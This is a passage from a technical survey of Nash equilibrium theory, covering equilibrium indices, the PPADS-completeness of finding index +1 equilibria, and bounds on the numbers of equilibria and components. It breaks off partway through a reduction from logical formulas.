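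In the equilibrium (L, ℓ) of the entry game, for example, player 1's payoffs from Out, L and R against ℓ are 2, 3 and 0. Their average payoffs are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, so the differences are 0, 1.5 and −0.5. Adding L's probabilities (0, 1, 0) to the payoffs against ℓ gives z₁ = (2, 4, 0). In the other direction, v = 3 turns z₁ back into the probabilities (0, 1, 0). Subtracting these probabilities and the differences (0, 1.5, −0.5) from z₁ then gives the original averages, (2, 1.5, 0.5).

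The other half of the theorem describes how the graph lies over the space of games. In the new variables, the projection from the graph to the games maps (G̃, z) to (G̃, g). The difference z − g consists of probabilities and payoffs from G̃, so it stays bounded as long as G̃ does. If we subtract t times this difference from z and raise t from 0 to 1, we deform the identity map into the projection, and points that start very far away never come near a given game. The graph therefore resembles a folded sheet over the space of games that one can flatten without tearing.

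### The degree of a component

Over a generic game, the sheet has finitely many layers, one for each equilibrium. The degree of an equilibrium is the sign of the determinant of the projection's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) at that point. The degree is +1 if the layer lies the right way up and −1 if it lies upside down.

The degrees of a generic game's equilibria sum to +1. When the sheet is flat, it has a single layer over each game, and that layer counts as +1 because it lies the right way up. As the sheet folds, layers over a game appear or vanish in pairs with opposite signs, and no layer can arrive from infinity, so the total stays at +1.

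If a game has a continuum of equilibria, we can assign a degree to each component instead. We choose a neighbourhood of the component that contains no other equilibria, even on its boundary. If the payoffs change slightly enough, no equilibrium can cross the boundary. Pahl shows that the degrees of the equilibria inside the neighbourhood then have the same sum for every generic game close enough to the original. This sum is the degree of the component.

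If a component's degree is not zero, every generic game nearby has an equilibrium in the neighbourhood, since an empty sum would make the degree zero. Nearby games that are not generic also have one, because they are limits of generic games. The degrees of all components sum to +1, so at least one is positive. Every finite game therefore has a component near which an equilibrium remains after any sufficiently small change in payoffs.

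### The same number from fixed points

The index can also be defined without using the space of all games. Nash proved that equilibria exist by constructing a continuous map f from the set of strategy profiles to itself whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria, so the displacement σ − f(σ) is zero exactly at the equilibria. If the Jacobian of the displacement is nonsingular at an equilibrium, the index of that equilibrium is the sign of the Jacobian's determinant. For a component, one changes the displacement slightly so that its zeros near the component are isolated and have nonsingular Jacobians, then adds up the signs of the determinants at those zeros.

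Many maps have the equilibria as their fixed points. A convenient one, by Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti, adds each player's payoffs to the player's probabilities and then takes the mixed strategy closest to the result. This map leaves every equilibrium unchanged, as the calculation with z above shows.

Govindan and Wilson showed in 1997, according to Pahl, that the degree equals the index computed with the map of Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti. Demichelis and Germano proved in 2000 that the index is the same for every map of this kind that also varies continuously with the payoffs. They also gave a more direct proof that index and degree agree, so the rest of this section uses "index" for both.

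### Strict equilibria and the sum rule

An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. The index of a strict equilibrium is always +1. Near the equilibrium, each player's equilibrium strategy still gives a higher payoff than that player's other strategies and has a probability close to 1. Adding payoffs to probabilities and taking the closest mixed strategy then gives exactly the equilibrium strategy. The map is constant near the equilibrium, so the displacement is σ minus a constant, and its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which has determinant 1.

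In the entry game, (L, ℓ) is strict, because player 1 would get 2 or 0 instead of 3 by deviating and player 2 would get 0 instead of 1. Its index is therefore +1. The segment is the only other component, so its index is 0.

If a game has only one component, the sum rule gives that component index +1 without any calculation. This applies to every two-player zero-sum game, the game with money on the table, and Kohlberg and Mertens's loop game. An outside option can therefore give a component with index 0, as in the entry game, or with index +1, as when player 1 gets more from staying out than from any outcome after entry. If the list of components omits one, however, its index is wrongly included in the index calculated for another.

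### Shapley's formula for two players

Lloyd Shapley introduced the index for two-player games in 1974, with a formula that applies to regular equilibria. An equilibrium is regular if both players use the same number k of pure strategies, no unused strategy is a best reply, and the indifference equations determine the probabilities uniquely. Let A and B be the tables of the two players' payoffs, restricted to the strategies they use. If all payoffs are positive, which one can arrange by adding a constant, the index is

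(−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · sign(det A · det B).

In the mismatching game from the third section, both players lose 1 if they make the same choice out of three. Adding 2 to every payoff gives matrices A and B with 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, and each has determinant 5. The equilibrium in which both players mix equally has k = 3, so its index is +1. The only other component, the loop, therefore has index 0.

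Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, use an equivalent formula with larger matrices that works without the added constant. When each player mixes two strategies, their version reduces to a simple rule. Let

α = a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ and β = b₁₁ + b₂₂ − b₁₂ − b₂₁,

where a and b are the players' payoffs. The index is −1 if α and β have the same sign and +1 if their signs differ.

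In the coordination game that follows entry, α = 3 + 1 = 4 and β = 1 + 3 = 4, so the mixed equilibrium has index −1. The two pure equilibria are strict, so each has index +1, and the indices sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one player wanted to match and the other to mismatch, α and β would have opposite signs, and the mixed equilibrium would have index +1.

### Perturbing the game and adding up

When a component is a continuum, or an equilibrium is not regular, one can find its index by changing the payoffs slightly and adding up the indices of the equilibria that appear nearby. The first section described two such changes to the entry game.

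With an extra ε for player 2 at (Out, r), two equilibria lie on or close to the old segment:

- (Out, r) is now strict, so its index is +1.
- In the other, player 1 mixes Out and L and player 2 mixes ℓ and r. Here α = 2 + 0 − 2 − 3 = −3 and β = 2 + 0 − (2 + ε) − 1 = −1 − ε. Both are negative, so the index is −1.

The sum is 0. If player 2 instead receives the extra ε at (Out, ℓ), the game has no equilibrium near the segment, so the sum is again 0. Both results match the sum rule.

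These changes also show what a fold in the graph looks like. Let δ be player 2's payoff at (Out, r) minus the payoff at (Out, ℓ), and let it vary from negative to positive. The equilibrium (L, ℓ) exists throughout. The other equilibria form a separate curve that exists only for δ ≥ 0. It starts at some positive δ, follows (Out, r) down to δ = 0, runs along the segment, and returns to positive values of δ through the mixed equilibria.

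A less artificial perturbation comes from the game in the third section in which player 2 observes whether player 1 chose T or B. Neither of its two components, one with T (the backward-induction outcome) and one with B, contains a strict equilibrium, so the sum rule does not give their indices. Savani and von Stengel also compute the equilibria of a version by Bagwell in which player 2 observes the wrong choice with probability 0.01. The noise changes the payoffs slightly:

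| | la | lb | ra | rb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 2 | 4.98, 1.99 | 3.02, 1.01 | 3, 1 |
| B | 6, 3 | 4.02, 3.99 | 5.98, 3.01 | 4, 4 |

The first letter of player 2's strategy is the response after seeing T, and the second is the response after seeing B. The noisy game has three isolated equilibria:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | α | β | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | rb | strict | strict | +1 |
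| T with probability 0.01, B with 0.99 | lb with 25/49, rb with 24/49 | 1.96 | 1 | −1 |
| T with probability 0.99, B with 0.01 | la with 24/49, lb with 25/49 | −1.96 | 1 | +1 |

As the noise shrinks to zero, the first two approach the component with B and the third approaches the component with T. The component with B therefore has index 0, and the backward-induction component has index +1.

In larger games, it can be hard to tell whether the perturbation is small enough and whether all the nearby equilibria have been found. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, points out that there is no general rule for either. In the entry game, we didn't have to choose a value for ε, because −1 − ε is negative for every positive ε. In 2009, Balthasar described a way to compute the index symbolically for components of two-player games, which Savani and von Stengel planned to add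 to Game Theory Explorer.

Game trees pose a further problem because their strategic forms have so many payoffs to perturb. Pahl shows that merging all equivalent mixed strategies first does not change any index. In one of his examples, player 2 has four plans, and an equal mixture of two of them always gives the same payoffs as an equal mixture of the other two, so merging equivalent mixtures flattens the tetrahedron of mixed strategies into a parallelogram. For trees, he also derives formulas that vary only the payoffs at the endings.

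Merging duplicate strategies leaves every index unchanged, even though the game with the duplicates allows more perturbations. Adding or deleting strategies that are strictly worse replies to an equilibrium also leaves that equilibrium's index unchanged.

### Completely mixed equilibria with more players

Shapley's formula covers only two players, but a similar determinant works for any number if the equilibrium is isolated and completely mixed. One pure strategy of each player serves as a reference. For each of the player's other strategies s, we take the payoff from the reference strategy minus the payoff from s, as a function of the probabilities of the non-reference strategies. These differences are all zero at the equilibrium. Pahl proves that the index of the equilibrium is the index of this zero, so if the Jacobian of the differences is nonsingular there, the index is the sign of its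 determinant.

The order of subtraction determines the sign of the displacement σ − f(σ). A map f that moves probability towards better strategies raises the probability of s when s has a higher payoff than the reference strategy. The s-coordinate of the displacement is then negative, so it has the same sign as the reference payoff minus the payoff from s.

In the three-player disagreement game from the previous section, take 0 as the reference strategy and let pᵢ be player i's probability of choosing 1. Player 1's payoff from 0 minus the payoff from 1 is p₂ + p₃ − 1, and the other players' differences have the same form. The Jacobian is

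| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Its determinant is 2, so the equilibrium at the centre of the cube has index +1. The loop around the cube is the only other component, so it must have index 0. Subtracting in the wrong order would change the sign of every row and give a determinant of −2.

For two players with two strategies each, the same method gives a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and −α and −β off it. Its determinant is −αβ, which gives the same rule as Shapley's formula.

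### When the determinant is zero

If the Jacobian is singular, the sign of its determinant gives no information. Pahl illustrates this with a game by E. Solan and O. N. Solan in which each player chooses a or b. The columns give the choices of players 2 and 3:

| | a, a | b, a | a, b | b, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1, 1 | −5, 0, 3 | 3, −5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 3, −5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

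All players choosing a is a strict equilibrium with index +1. There is also a completely mixed equilibrium in which everyone plays a with probability 1/2. The sum rule would give its index only if we had found every other component. Let z, x and y be the amounts by which players 1, 2 and 3 raise their probabilities of a above 1/2. The indifference conditions are then, apart from a factor of 4,

x − y + xy = 0

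y − z + yz = 0

z − x + zx = 0.

Without the products, the three left-hand sides add up to zero, so the Jacobian at the equilibrium is singular.

Pahl's method avoids perturbations by using a formula that Eisenbud and Levine published in 1977. It starts from all power series in the unknowns, and treats two of them as equal if the equations imply that they are. Suppose the resulting system has a finite dimension D. An ideal is a set of its elements that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the system. Let M be the dimension of a largest ideal in which the product of any two elements is zero. Then

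|index| = D − 2M.

In the example, the second equation gives y = z/(1 + z) and the third gives x = z/(1 − z). Substituting both into the first gives 3z²/(1 − z²) = 0. Near the equilibrium, this means z² = 0. Every power series therefore reduces to a + bz, so D = 2. The multiples of z form an ideal in which all products are zero, so M = 1. The index is 2 − 2 · 1 = 0.

We can check this with a perturbation. The left-hand side, 3z²/(1 − z²), touches zero without crossing it. If player 1 receives a small bonus of 4δ for playing a, the equation becomes 3z²/(1 − z²) = −δ, which has no solution nearby. If player 1 instead receives a penalty of the same size, there are two solutions, z = ±√(δ/(3 + δ)). The left-hand side slopes in opposite directions at these two points, so their indices are +1 and −1.

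The formula becomes simpler if the rank of the Jacobian is at most one below full. The system then reduces to one equation in one unknown, as it did here, and D is the order of its root. An even order gives index 0 and an odd order gives +1 or −1. A singular Jacobian therefore does not imply index 0. For example, z³ changes sign at its root, and Pahl shows that a three-player game can have a completely mixed equilibrium of this kind. Every isolated completely mixed equilibrium of a game with three players and two strategies each meets the rank condition, so its index is −1, 0 or +1. Under this condition, arbitrarily small payoff changes can remove an equilibrium with index 0, which is not true of all components with index 0.

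### Equilibria with any index

In general fixed-point theory, an isolated fixed point in two or more dimensions can have any integer as its index. It was less clear whether the same holds for isolated equilibria of games. An isolated completely mixed equilibrium of a two-player game always has index +1 or −1, because the indifference equations are linear and have an isolated solution only if their matrix is nonsingular. Govindan, von Schemde and von Stengel showed in 2004 that an equilibrium component of a two-player game can have any index, but their construction uses continua of equilibria.

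Pahl proves that with three players even a single point can have any index: for every integer n, some three-player game has an isolated completely mixed equilibrium with index n. The proof begins with two equations in two unknowns. Squaring a complex number x + iy doubles its angle, so if (x, y) goes once around the origin, the point (x² − y², 2xy) goes around twice. The equations

x² − y² = 0 and 2xy = 0

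therefore have an isolated solution at the origin with index 2. The algebraic formula agrees. Since xy = 0 and x² = y², every power series reduces to a combination of 1, x, y and x², so D = 4. The square of ax + by is (a² + b²)x², which is zero only if a and b are. The largest ideal with zero products therefore consists of the multiples of x², so M = 1 and D − 2M = 2.

Higher powers give larger positive indices, and reflecting the plane before taking the power gives negative ones. The pair x² = 0 and y = 0 gives index 0. Pahl then uses Datta's construction to turn each pair of equations into the indifference conditions of a three-player game. The construction leaves the algebraic system unchanged, so it preserves the absolute value of the index. A second formula by Eisenbud and Levine determines the sign. If the sign is wrong, rescaling one player's indifference condition corrects it.

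The method does not yet cover most components in generic game trees. These are often continua in which some players never use some of their strategies. Pahl notes that merging duplicate strategies and deleting inferior replies may not reduce these components to a completely mixed point.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium with index +1

Several approaches to equilibrium selection favour equilibria with index +1. Von Schemde and von Stengel showed in 2008 that an equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game has index +1 if and only if adding strategies that are inferior replies to it can make it the only equilibrium. Govindan and colleagues extended this to isolated equilibria of all finite games in 2023. In the entry game, for example, the coordination game has three equilibria, including (L, ℓ). Adding Out, with payoffs (2, 2 + ε) against ℓ and (2, 2) against r, makes (L, ℓ) the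 only equilibrium, although player 1 would lose by switching from L to Out.

Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium with index +1 in a nondegenerate two-player game is PPADS-complete. A problem in PPADS amounts to a search in a directed graph where every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The graph therefore consists of lines, cycles and possibly isolated nodes. It can have 2ⁿ nodes, so the input provides two small circuits that compute the next and the previous node, instead of a list of all nodes. The input also includes one node where a line starts. The task in PPADS is to find a sink, which is a node where a line stops. In the class PPAD, any end of a line other than the given start is a solution. Following the line from the given start always leads to a sink, but may take exponentially many steps.

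Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding an arbitrary equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Asking for an equilibrium of index +1 changes the task from finding any end of a line to finding a sink, the task in PPADS problems. Every sink is an end of a line, so PPADS problems are at least as hard as PPAD problems. Nobody has shown that they are no harder, and Beame and colleagues proved in 1998 that a large family of standard proof techniques cannot show it.

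The connection comes from the paths of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which keep all labels present except one, the missing label. The algorithm starts at the pair of origins of the best-response polytopes, to which Shapley's theory assigns index −1. Von Stengel shows that the two ends of such a path have opposite indices. His proof puts the binding inequalities at a corner into a matrix, in the order of their labels. Moving along an edge replaces one column and changes the sign of the determinant. If the new label duplicates one already present, exchanging the two columns with that label changes the sign back, and the path continues. At the last step the new label is the missing one, so there is no exchange and the sign stays reversed.

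When L is the missing label in the entry game with the extra ε at (Out, r), one path starts at the origins. Player 1's point moves towards L until it gains the label ℓ. Player 2's point then moves towards ℓ until it gains the label L, and the path ends at (L, ℓ). A second path, which does not pass through the origins, connects (Out, r) with the mixed equilibrium near the segment. If the missing label is Out instead, one path connects the origins with (Out, r) and another connects the mixed equilibrium with (L, ℓ). Every path has one endpoint of index −1 and one of index +1.

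For a fixed missing label, the paths therefore form a graph of the required kind. The origins are the given start, the equilibria with index −1 are the other starts, and those with index +1 are the sinks. The determinants at any corner give the path's direction there, so one can compute the next and previous corners without knowing the rest of the path. This proves that the problem is in PPADS.

To prove that it is as hard as any problem in the class, Kontogiannis and colleagues turn an arbitrary graph of this kind into a game:

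1. They draw the arrows as staircase-shaped paths on a grid. Where two paths cross, they reconnect them so that they no longer do, which can change which start leads to which sink but creates no new ends.
2. They construct a continuous map of the square whose fixed points lie at the ends of the paths, except for the given start. The index is +1 at sinks and −1 at starts.
3. They translate the map into a system of linear inequalities and then into a game in which player 2's payoff is 1 for matching player 1's choice and 0 otherwise. They show that the indices stay the same at each step.
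4. They change the payoffs slightly to make the game nondegenerate without changing the indices or adding equilibria.

An equilibrium with index +1 in the resulting game then identifies a sink of the original graph. Earlier problems known to be PPADS-complete used circuits or Turing machines to describe their input, and in 2019 Daskalakis asked for a natural PPADS-complete problem that does not use them. The input to this problem is two payoff tables.

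The theorem assumes that the game is nondegenerate, but deciding whether a two-player game is degenerate is NP-complete. Kontogiannis and colleagues therefore also consider a version for arbitrary two-player games, where a solution is either a regular equilibrium with index +1 or an equilibrium that is not regular. This version is also PPADS-complete. In both versions, any equilibrium of the required kind is a solution, but finding the particular one that the Lemke–Howson algorithm reaches from the origins is PSPACE-complete, as Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2013.

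## How many components a game can have

One can measure an equilibrium set by its number of equilibria, extreme equilibria, maximal Nash subsets or components. The four numbers can all differ, as these two-player games show:

| Game | Equilibria | Extreme equilibria | Maximal Nash subsets | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry game | infinite | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Kohlberg and Mertens's loop game | infinite | 6 | 6 | 1 |
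| Game by Borm and colleagues | infinite | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Mismatching game, three options | infinite | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Mismatching game, five options | infinite | 21 | 31 | 2 |

In the mismatching game with five options, both players lose 1 if they choose the same option and get 0 otherwise. If player 1 uses only some of the options and player 2 uses only the others, their choices never match, so neither can gain by deviating. There are 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways to divide the options so that each player has at least one, and each division gives a maximal Nash subset. The extreme equilibria in these subsets are the 5 · 4 = 20 pairs of different options. There is also an isolated equilibrium in which both players mix all five options equally, which brings the totals to 31 maximal Nash subsets and 21 extreme equilibria.

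Every component contains at least one extreme equilibrium and at least one maximal Nash subset, so a game has at least as many of each as it has components. In a nondegenerate two-player game, every equilibrium is an isolated point, and the numbers of equilibria, extreme equilibria, maximal Nash subsets and components are equal.

### Why generic games have an odd number of equilibria

Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that generic games have an odd number of equilibria, and Harsanyi gave another proof in 1973. The result also follows from the sum rule for indices. Every equilibrium of a generic game has index +1 or −1, and the indices sum to +1. If q equilibria have index −1, then q + 1 have index +1, so there are 2q + 1 in total.

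The same argument shows that a generic game with several pure equilibria must also have mixed ones. Each pure equilibrium of a generic game is strict, so its index is +1. A generic game with m pure equilibria therefore has at least m − 1 mixed equilibria with index −1, and at least 2m − 1 equilibria in total.

McLennan (1997), in *The maximal generic number of pure Nash equilibria*, showed that the maximum of m, the number of pure equilibria in a generic game, is the number of combinations of pure strategies divided by the number of strategies of the player who has the most. It cannot be larger, because that player has only one best reply to each combination of the others' strategies. For three players with two strategies each, the maximum is 8/2 = 4. This is reached, for example, when each player chooses 0 or 1 and everyone receives 1 if the total is even and 0 otherwise. The four combinations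 with an even total are strict equilibria, so every generic game close to this one has at least 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 equilibria.

### The coordination game

Suppose two players each choose one of n options, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A player's expected payoff from an option is the probability that the other player chooses it, so in equilibrium each player uses only the options that the other is most likely to choose. Both players must therefore use the same options, with equal probabilities. Every nonempty set of options gives one such equilibrium, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria.

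Shapley's formula gives an equilibrium with k options the index (−1)ᵏ⁺¹, because the two payoff matrices are the same and the product of their determinants is positive. For n = 3, the equilibria are:

| Options each player mixes | Number of equilibria | Index of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 |

The sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

### The largest number in two-player games

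Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in 1997 that no nondegenerate n × n game has more equilibria than the coordination game. They proved this for n up to 3. According to their abstract, as quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), they also showed that for every odd number from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1, some n × n game has exactly that many equilibria.

The best-response polytopes provide an upper bound. In a nondegenerate game, each equilibrium uses a different vertex of player 1's polytope, and none uses the origin. The polytope has n dimensions and at most 2n sides, and a theorem that McMullen proved in 1970 gives the largest number of vertices such a polytope can have. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then the maximum is

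C(3k, k) + C(3k − 1, k − 1) if n = 2k,

2 · C(3k + 1, k) if n = 2k + 1.

Hans Keiding used this bound in 1997. The bound grows like 2.6ⁿ/√n, faster than 2ⁿ, so it proves the conjecture only for small n. For n = 4, it allows 19 equilibria, which Keiding reduced to the conjectured 15 using a list of the 37 possible types of polytope. McLennan and Park proved the same result without the list in *Generic 4 x 4 two person games have at most 15 Nash equilibria* (1999), using lemmas that restrict which equilibria can occur together.

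In 1999, von Stengel disproved the conjecture with a 6 × 6 game that has 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63. The construction uses dual cyclic polytopes, which have the largest possible number of vertices. Each vertex corresponds to a string with a 1 for every side it lies on and a 0 for every other side. A string with the right number of 1s describes a vertex exactly when every block of 1s between two 0s has even length.

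An equilibrium pairs a vertex of one polytope with a vertex of the other that has exactly the labels the first lacks. In a 4 × 4 game, for example, the string 01101100 represents a vertex with labels 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the missing labels are 1, 4, 7 and 8. If both polytopes have their labels in the same order, the missing labels give the string 10010011, which does not represent a vertex because the second 1 stands alone between two 0s. Von Stengel swaps labels 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on in the second polytope. The missing labels then give 01100011, which does represent a vertex. For 4 × 4 games, the swap raises the number of equilibria from 11 to 15.

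For even n, this construction gives about 2.414ⁿ/√n equilibria. For odd n, one can add a new strategy for each player to the game with n − 1 strategies, yielding a payoff of 1 if both players use their new strategies and 0 otherwise. If the old game has m equilibria with positive payoffs, the new one has 2m + 1: the m old equilibria, m that mix an old equilibrium with the new strategies, and one in which both players use only their new strategies.

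| n | Coordination game | Von Stengel's construction | Vertex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| 6 | 63 | 75 | 111 |
| 7 | 127 | 151 | 239 |
| 8 | 255 | 383 | 659 |

The case n = 5 remained open for 25 years. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024), in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, proved that the maximum is 31. The proof relies on equilibria at neighbouring vertices having opposite indices. A triangular face can therefore have at most two equilibrium vertices, because all three of its vertices are neighbours. More generally, the equilibria with index +1 form a set of vertices with no two neighbours, and so do those with index −1. The two sets have the same size when the origin, which has index −1, is included. The number of equilibria, counting the origin, is therefore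 at most the total size of the largest pair of such sets. A computer check of 159,375 types of polytope, with a separate argument for the remaining types, showed that this total is at most 32, which leaves at most 31 equilibria without the origin.

The Quint–Shubik conjecture is therefore true for n up to 5 and false from 6 onwards. The maximum for 6 × 6 games is still unknown, but it lies between 75 and 111. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, prove that no other labelling of the same two polytopes gives more than 75. They conjecture that no other polytopes give more than 75 either, but there are too many types of polytope to check.

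The bound of 2ⁿ − 1 does hold for nondegenerate games in which both players always receive the same payoff, as Quint and Shubik proved in 2002.

### Games with unequal numbers of strategies

If one player has only two strategies and the other has n, the maximum is n + 1 for even n and n for odd n. If player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has n, player 1's polytope is three-dimensional and has at most 2n + 2 vertices, so the game has at most 2n + 1 equilibria. The 2026 paper shows that some games reach this bound for n = 3 and every n ≥ 5.

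For every vertex to be an equilibrium, the indices must alternate around each face, so every face must have an even number of sides. This condition is also sufficient, because one can then colour the faces with three colours so that the three faces at each vertex all differ. Using the colours as labels gives every vertex a complete set, and one can turn this labelled polytope into a game. For n = 4, the faces would have to be six quadrilaterals and one hexagon. No such polytope exists, and the maximum is 7 instead of 9.

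For 4 × 5 games, the vertex bound is 26, but the maximum is 17. Ickstadt and colleagues established this by computer, testing every labelling of the 39 · 68 pairs of polytopes that could have allowed more. But if one player's number of strategies stays fixed and the other's, n, grows, almost every vertex can be an equilibrium. The share of vertices that cannot be equilibria shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

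Games built from cyclic polytopes are unlikely to arise in practice. Their payoffs vary widely in size, and small rounding errors change the number of equilibria. In small cases, the number of digits needed to write the payoffs precisely enough grows in proportion to the polytope's dimension.

### Random payoffs

If all payoffs come independently from the same continuous distribution, the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the number of players and strategies. The chance that a player's strategy is the best reply to the others is 1 divided by that player's number of strategies. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that a combination of strategies is an equilibrium, and adding this probability over all combinations gives 1.

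Including mixed equilibria raises the average number of equilibria. In a random 2 × 2 game, there is a 1/4 chance that both players' best replies depend on what the other does. Half of these games have two pure equilibria and a mixed one. In the other half, the best replies cycle and the only equilibrium is mixed. All other games have one pure equilibrium. The chance of three equilibria is therefore 1/8, and the average number is 7/8 + 3 · 1/8 = 1.25. McLennan and Johannes Berg showed in 2005 that, under certain assumptions about the distribution, the average grows exponentially as both players' numbers of strategies increase.

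### Components in degenerate games

The entry game has two components, so oddness does not extend to components of degenerate games. It can fail even if there are only finitely many equilibria:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibria are (T, ℓ) and (B, r), because T is strictly better than B if there is any chance that the other player chooses ℓ, and ℓ is strictly better than r if there is any chance that the other player chooses T. (T, ℓ) is strict and has index +1, so (B, r) has index 0.

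The index still limits how many components can have a nonzero index. After a small generic change in payoffs, the indices of the equilibria near a component sum to that component's index. Each of these equilibria contributes +1 or −1, so a component with index d has at least |d| equilibria near it. Components lie a positive distance apart, so no equilibrium counts towards two of them.

The absolute values of the indices therefore sum to at most the number of equilibria in the new game, so at most that many components have a nonzero index. A 5 × 5 game can thus have at most 31 such components.

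The argument does not cover components with index 0, because the new game may have no equilibrium near them. In the table above, if both players' payoffs at (B, r) are lowered slightly, that equilibrium disappears and only (T, ℓ) remains. If both payoffs are raised slightly instead, (B, r) becomes strict and a mixed equilibrium appears nearby. Different components with index 0 may need different payoff changes to keep an equilibrium nearby, so there may be no single generic game that has an equilibrium near each one.

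For two-player games, the vertex bound also applies to these components. Each component corresponds to a separate piece of the graph of extreme equilibria, and each piece contains at least one vertex of player 1's polytope other than the origin. There are therefore at most as many components as such vertices. McMullen's bound holds for all polytopes, including those of degenerate games, so no 6 × 6 game has more than 111 components. For 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games, the vertex bound equals the generic maximum, so degenerate games of these sizes also have at most 3 and 7 components, respectively. For 4 × 4 games, the bound is 19, while a generic game has at most 15 components.

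*On the structure of the set of Nash equilibria of weakly nondegenerate bimatrix games* (1998) proves that the upper bound on the number of equilibria in nondegenerate n × n games also applies to the number of components in weakly nondegenerate n × n games, a larger class that includes games with infinitely many equilibria.

### Games that are almost zero-sum

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two payoff matrices add up to zero and there is only one component. The next simplest class by rank is rank-1 games, where the sum has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald showed that rank-1 games can have arbitrarily many components.

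Theobald (2007), in *Enumerating the Nash Equilibria of Rank 1-Games*, gives their example, in which both players choose a number from 1 to d. If player 1 chooses i and player 2 chooses j, the payoffs are

a = 2ij − i² + j² and b = 2ij + i² − j².

The two players' payoffs sum to 4ij, which has rank 1. Player 1's payoff equals 2j² − (i − j)² and player 2's equals 2i² − (i − j)², so each player wants to match the other. This gives d strict equilibria, and the sum rule implies at least d − 1 more.

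A player's best replies to a mixed strategy are the numbers closest to the other player's average. A player can therefore mix only between two neighbouring numbers, and only if the other player's average lies exactly halfway between them. In each of the d − 1 mixed equilibria, both players choose the same two neighbouring numbers with probability 1/2 each. Together with the d pure equilibria, this gives exactly 2d − 1 equilibria, each of which is a component.

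Von Stengel later constructed rank-1 games with exponentially many equilibria in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012). Finding one equilibrium still takes only polynomial time with the algorithm in *Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2010) by Adsul, Garg and colleagues. That paper also gives a method that lists all equilibria by following a single path.

### Three or more players

For generic games with more players, the most precise bound covers completely mixed equilibria. In *The Maximal Number of Regular Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria*, McKelvey and McLennan (1997) proved that the exact maximum is the count described earlier, in which the unknowns are distributed so that no player receives their own. They also showed how to construct a game that reaches it.

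If every player has two strategies, each has one unknown, so this is the number of ways to rearrange N items so that none stays in its place:

| Players | Largest number of completely mixed equilibria |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,334,961 |

The table gives a maximum of 1 for 2 × 2 games, but a 2 × 2 coordination game has three equilibria. This maximum therefore does not bound all equilibria of a generic game, although *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) describes it that way. Adding the maxima for every choice of supports does bound the total. With three players and two strategies each, there are at most four pure equilibria, two completely mixed ones, and one for each of the six choices of supports in which one player plays a pure strategy and the others mix. The sum is 12, but a generic game has an odd number of equilibria,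 so it has at most 11. The true maximum may be lower, because the supports might not all be able to reach their maxima in the same game.

A game with few equilibria can still have complicated equations. Orzech and Rinard (2026), in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, prove that for any number of players from four up, there is a game with whole-number payoffs and a single, completely mixed equilibrium whose probabilities are roots of irreducible polynomials. The degree of these polynomials is the number in the table, which is 9 for four players and more than a million for ten.

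Real algebraic geometry bounds the number of components even in degenerate games, where these counts give no bound. John Milnor and René Thom showed in the 1960s that the set of real solutions to polynomial equations of degree at most D in M unknowns has at most D(2D − 1)ᴹ⁻¹ components. To apply this bound to Datta's conditions for equilibrium, we replace each probability and each shortfall with the square of a new unknown. Squares are never negative, so the inequalities hold automatically and only equations remain.

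If the game has N players and K pure strategies in total, there are 2K unknowns. The expected payoffs had degree N − 1 before the substitution and have degree 2(N − 1) after it. Squaring the solutions gives back the equilibrium set, and this continuous step cannot increase the number of components. Every finite game therefore has at most

2(N − 1)(4N − 5)²ᴷ⁻¹

components. The bound is very loose. The entry game has two players and five pure strategies in total (Out, L, R, ℓ and r), so the bound allows it 2 · 3⁹ = 39,366 components. For three players with two strategies each, it allows almost eight billion.

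### How hard it is to count

Even for two players, counting components is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove this by turning a formula into a game. The formula has n variables and consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its literals to be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. Each player can choose a literal, a variable, a clause or an extra strategy f, with these payoffs:

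- Two literals pay both players 1, unless they contradict each other, in which case both get −2.
- A variable pays 2 − n against its own two literals and 2 against all others. A clause pays 2 − n against the literals it contains and 2 against all others.
- f pays 0 against f and 1 against everything else.
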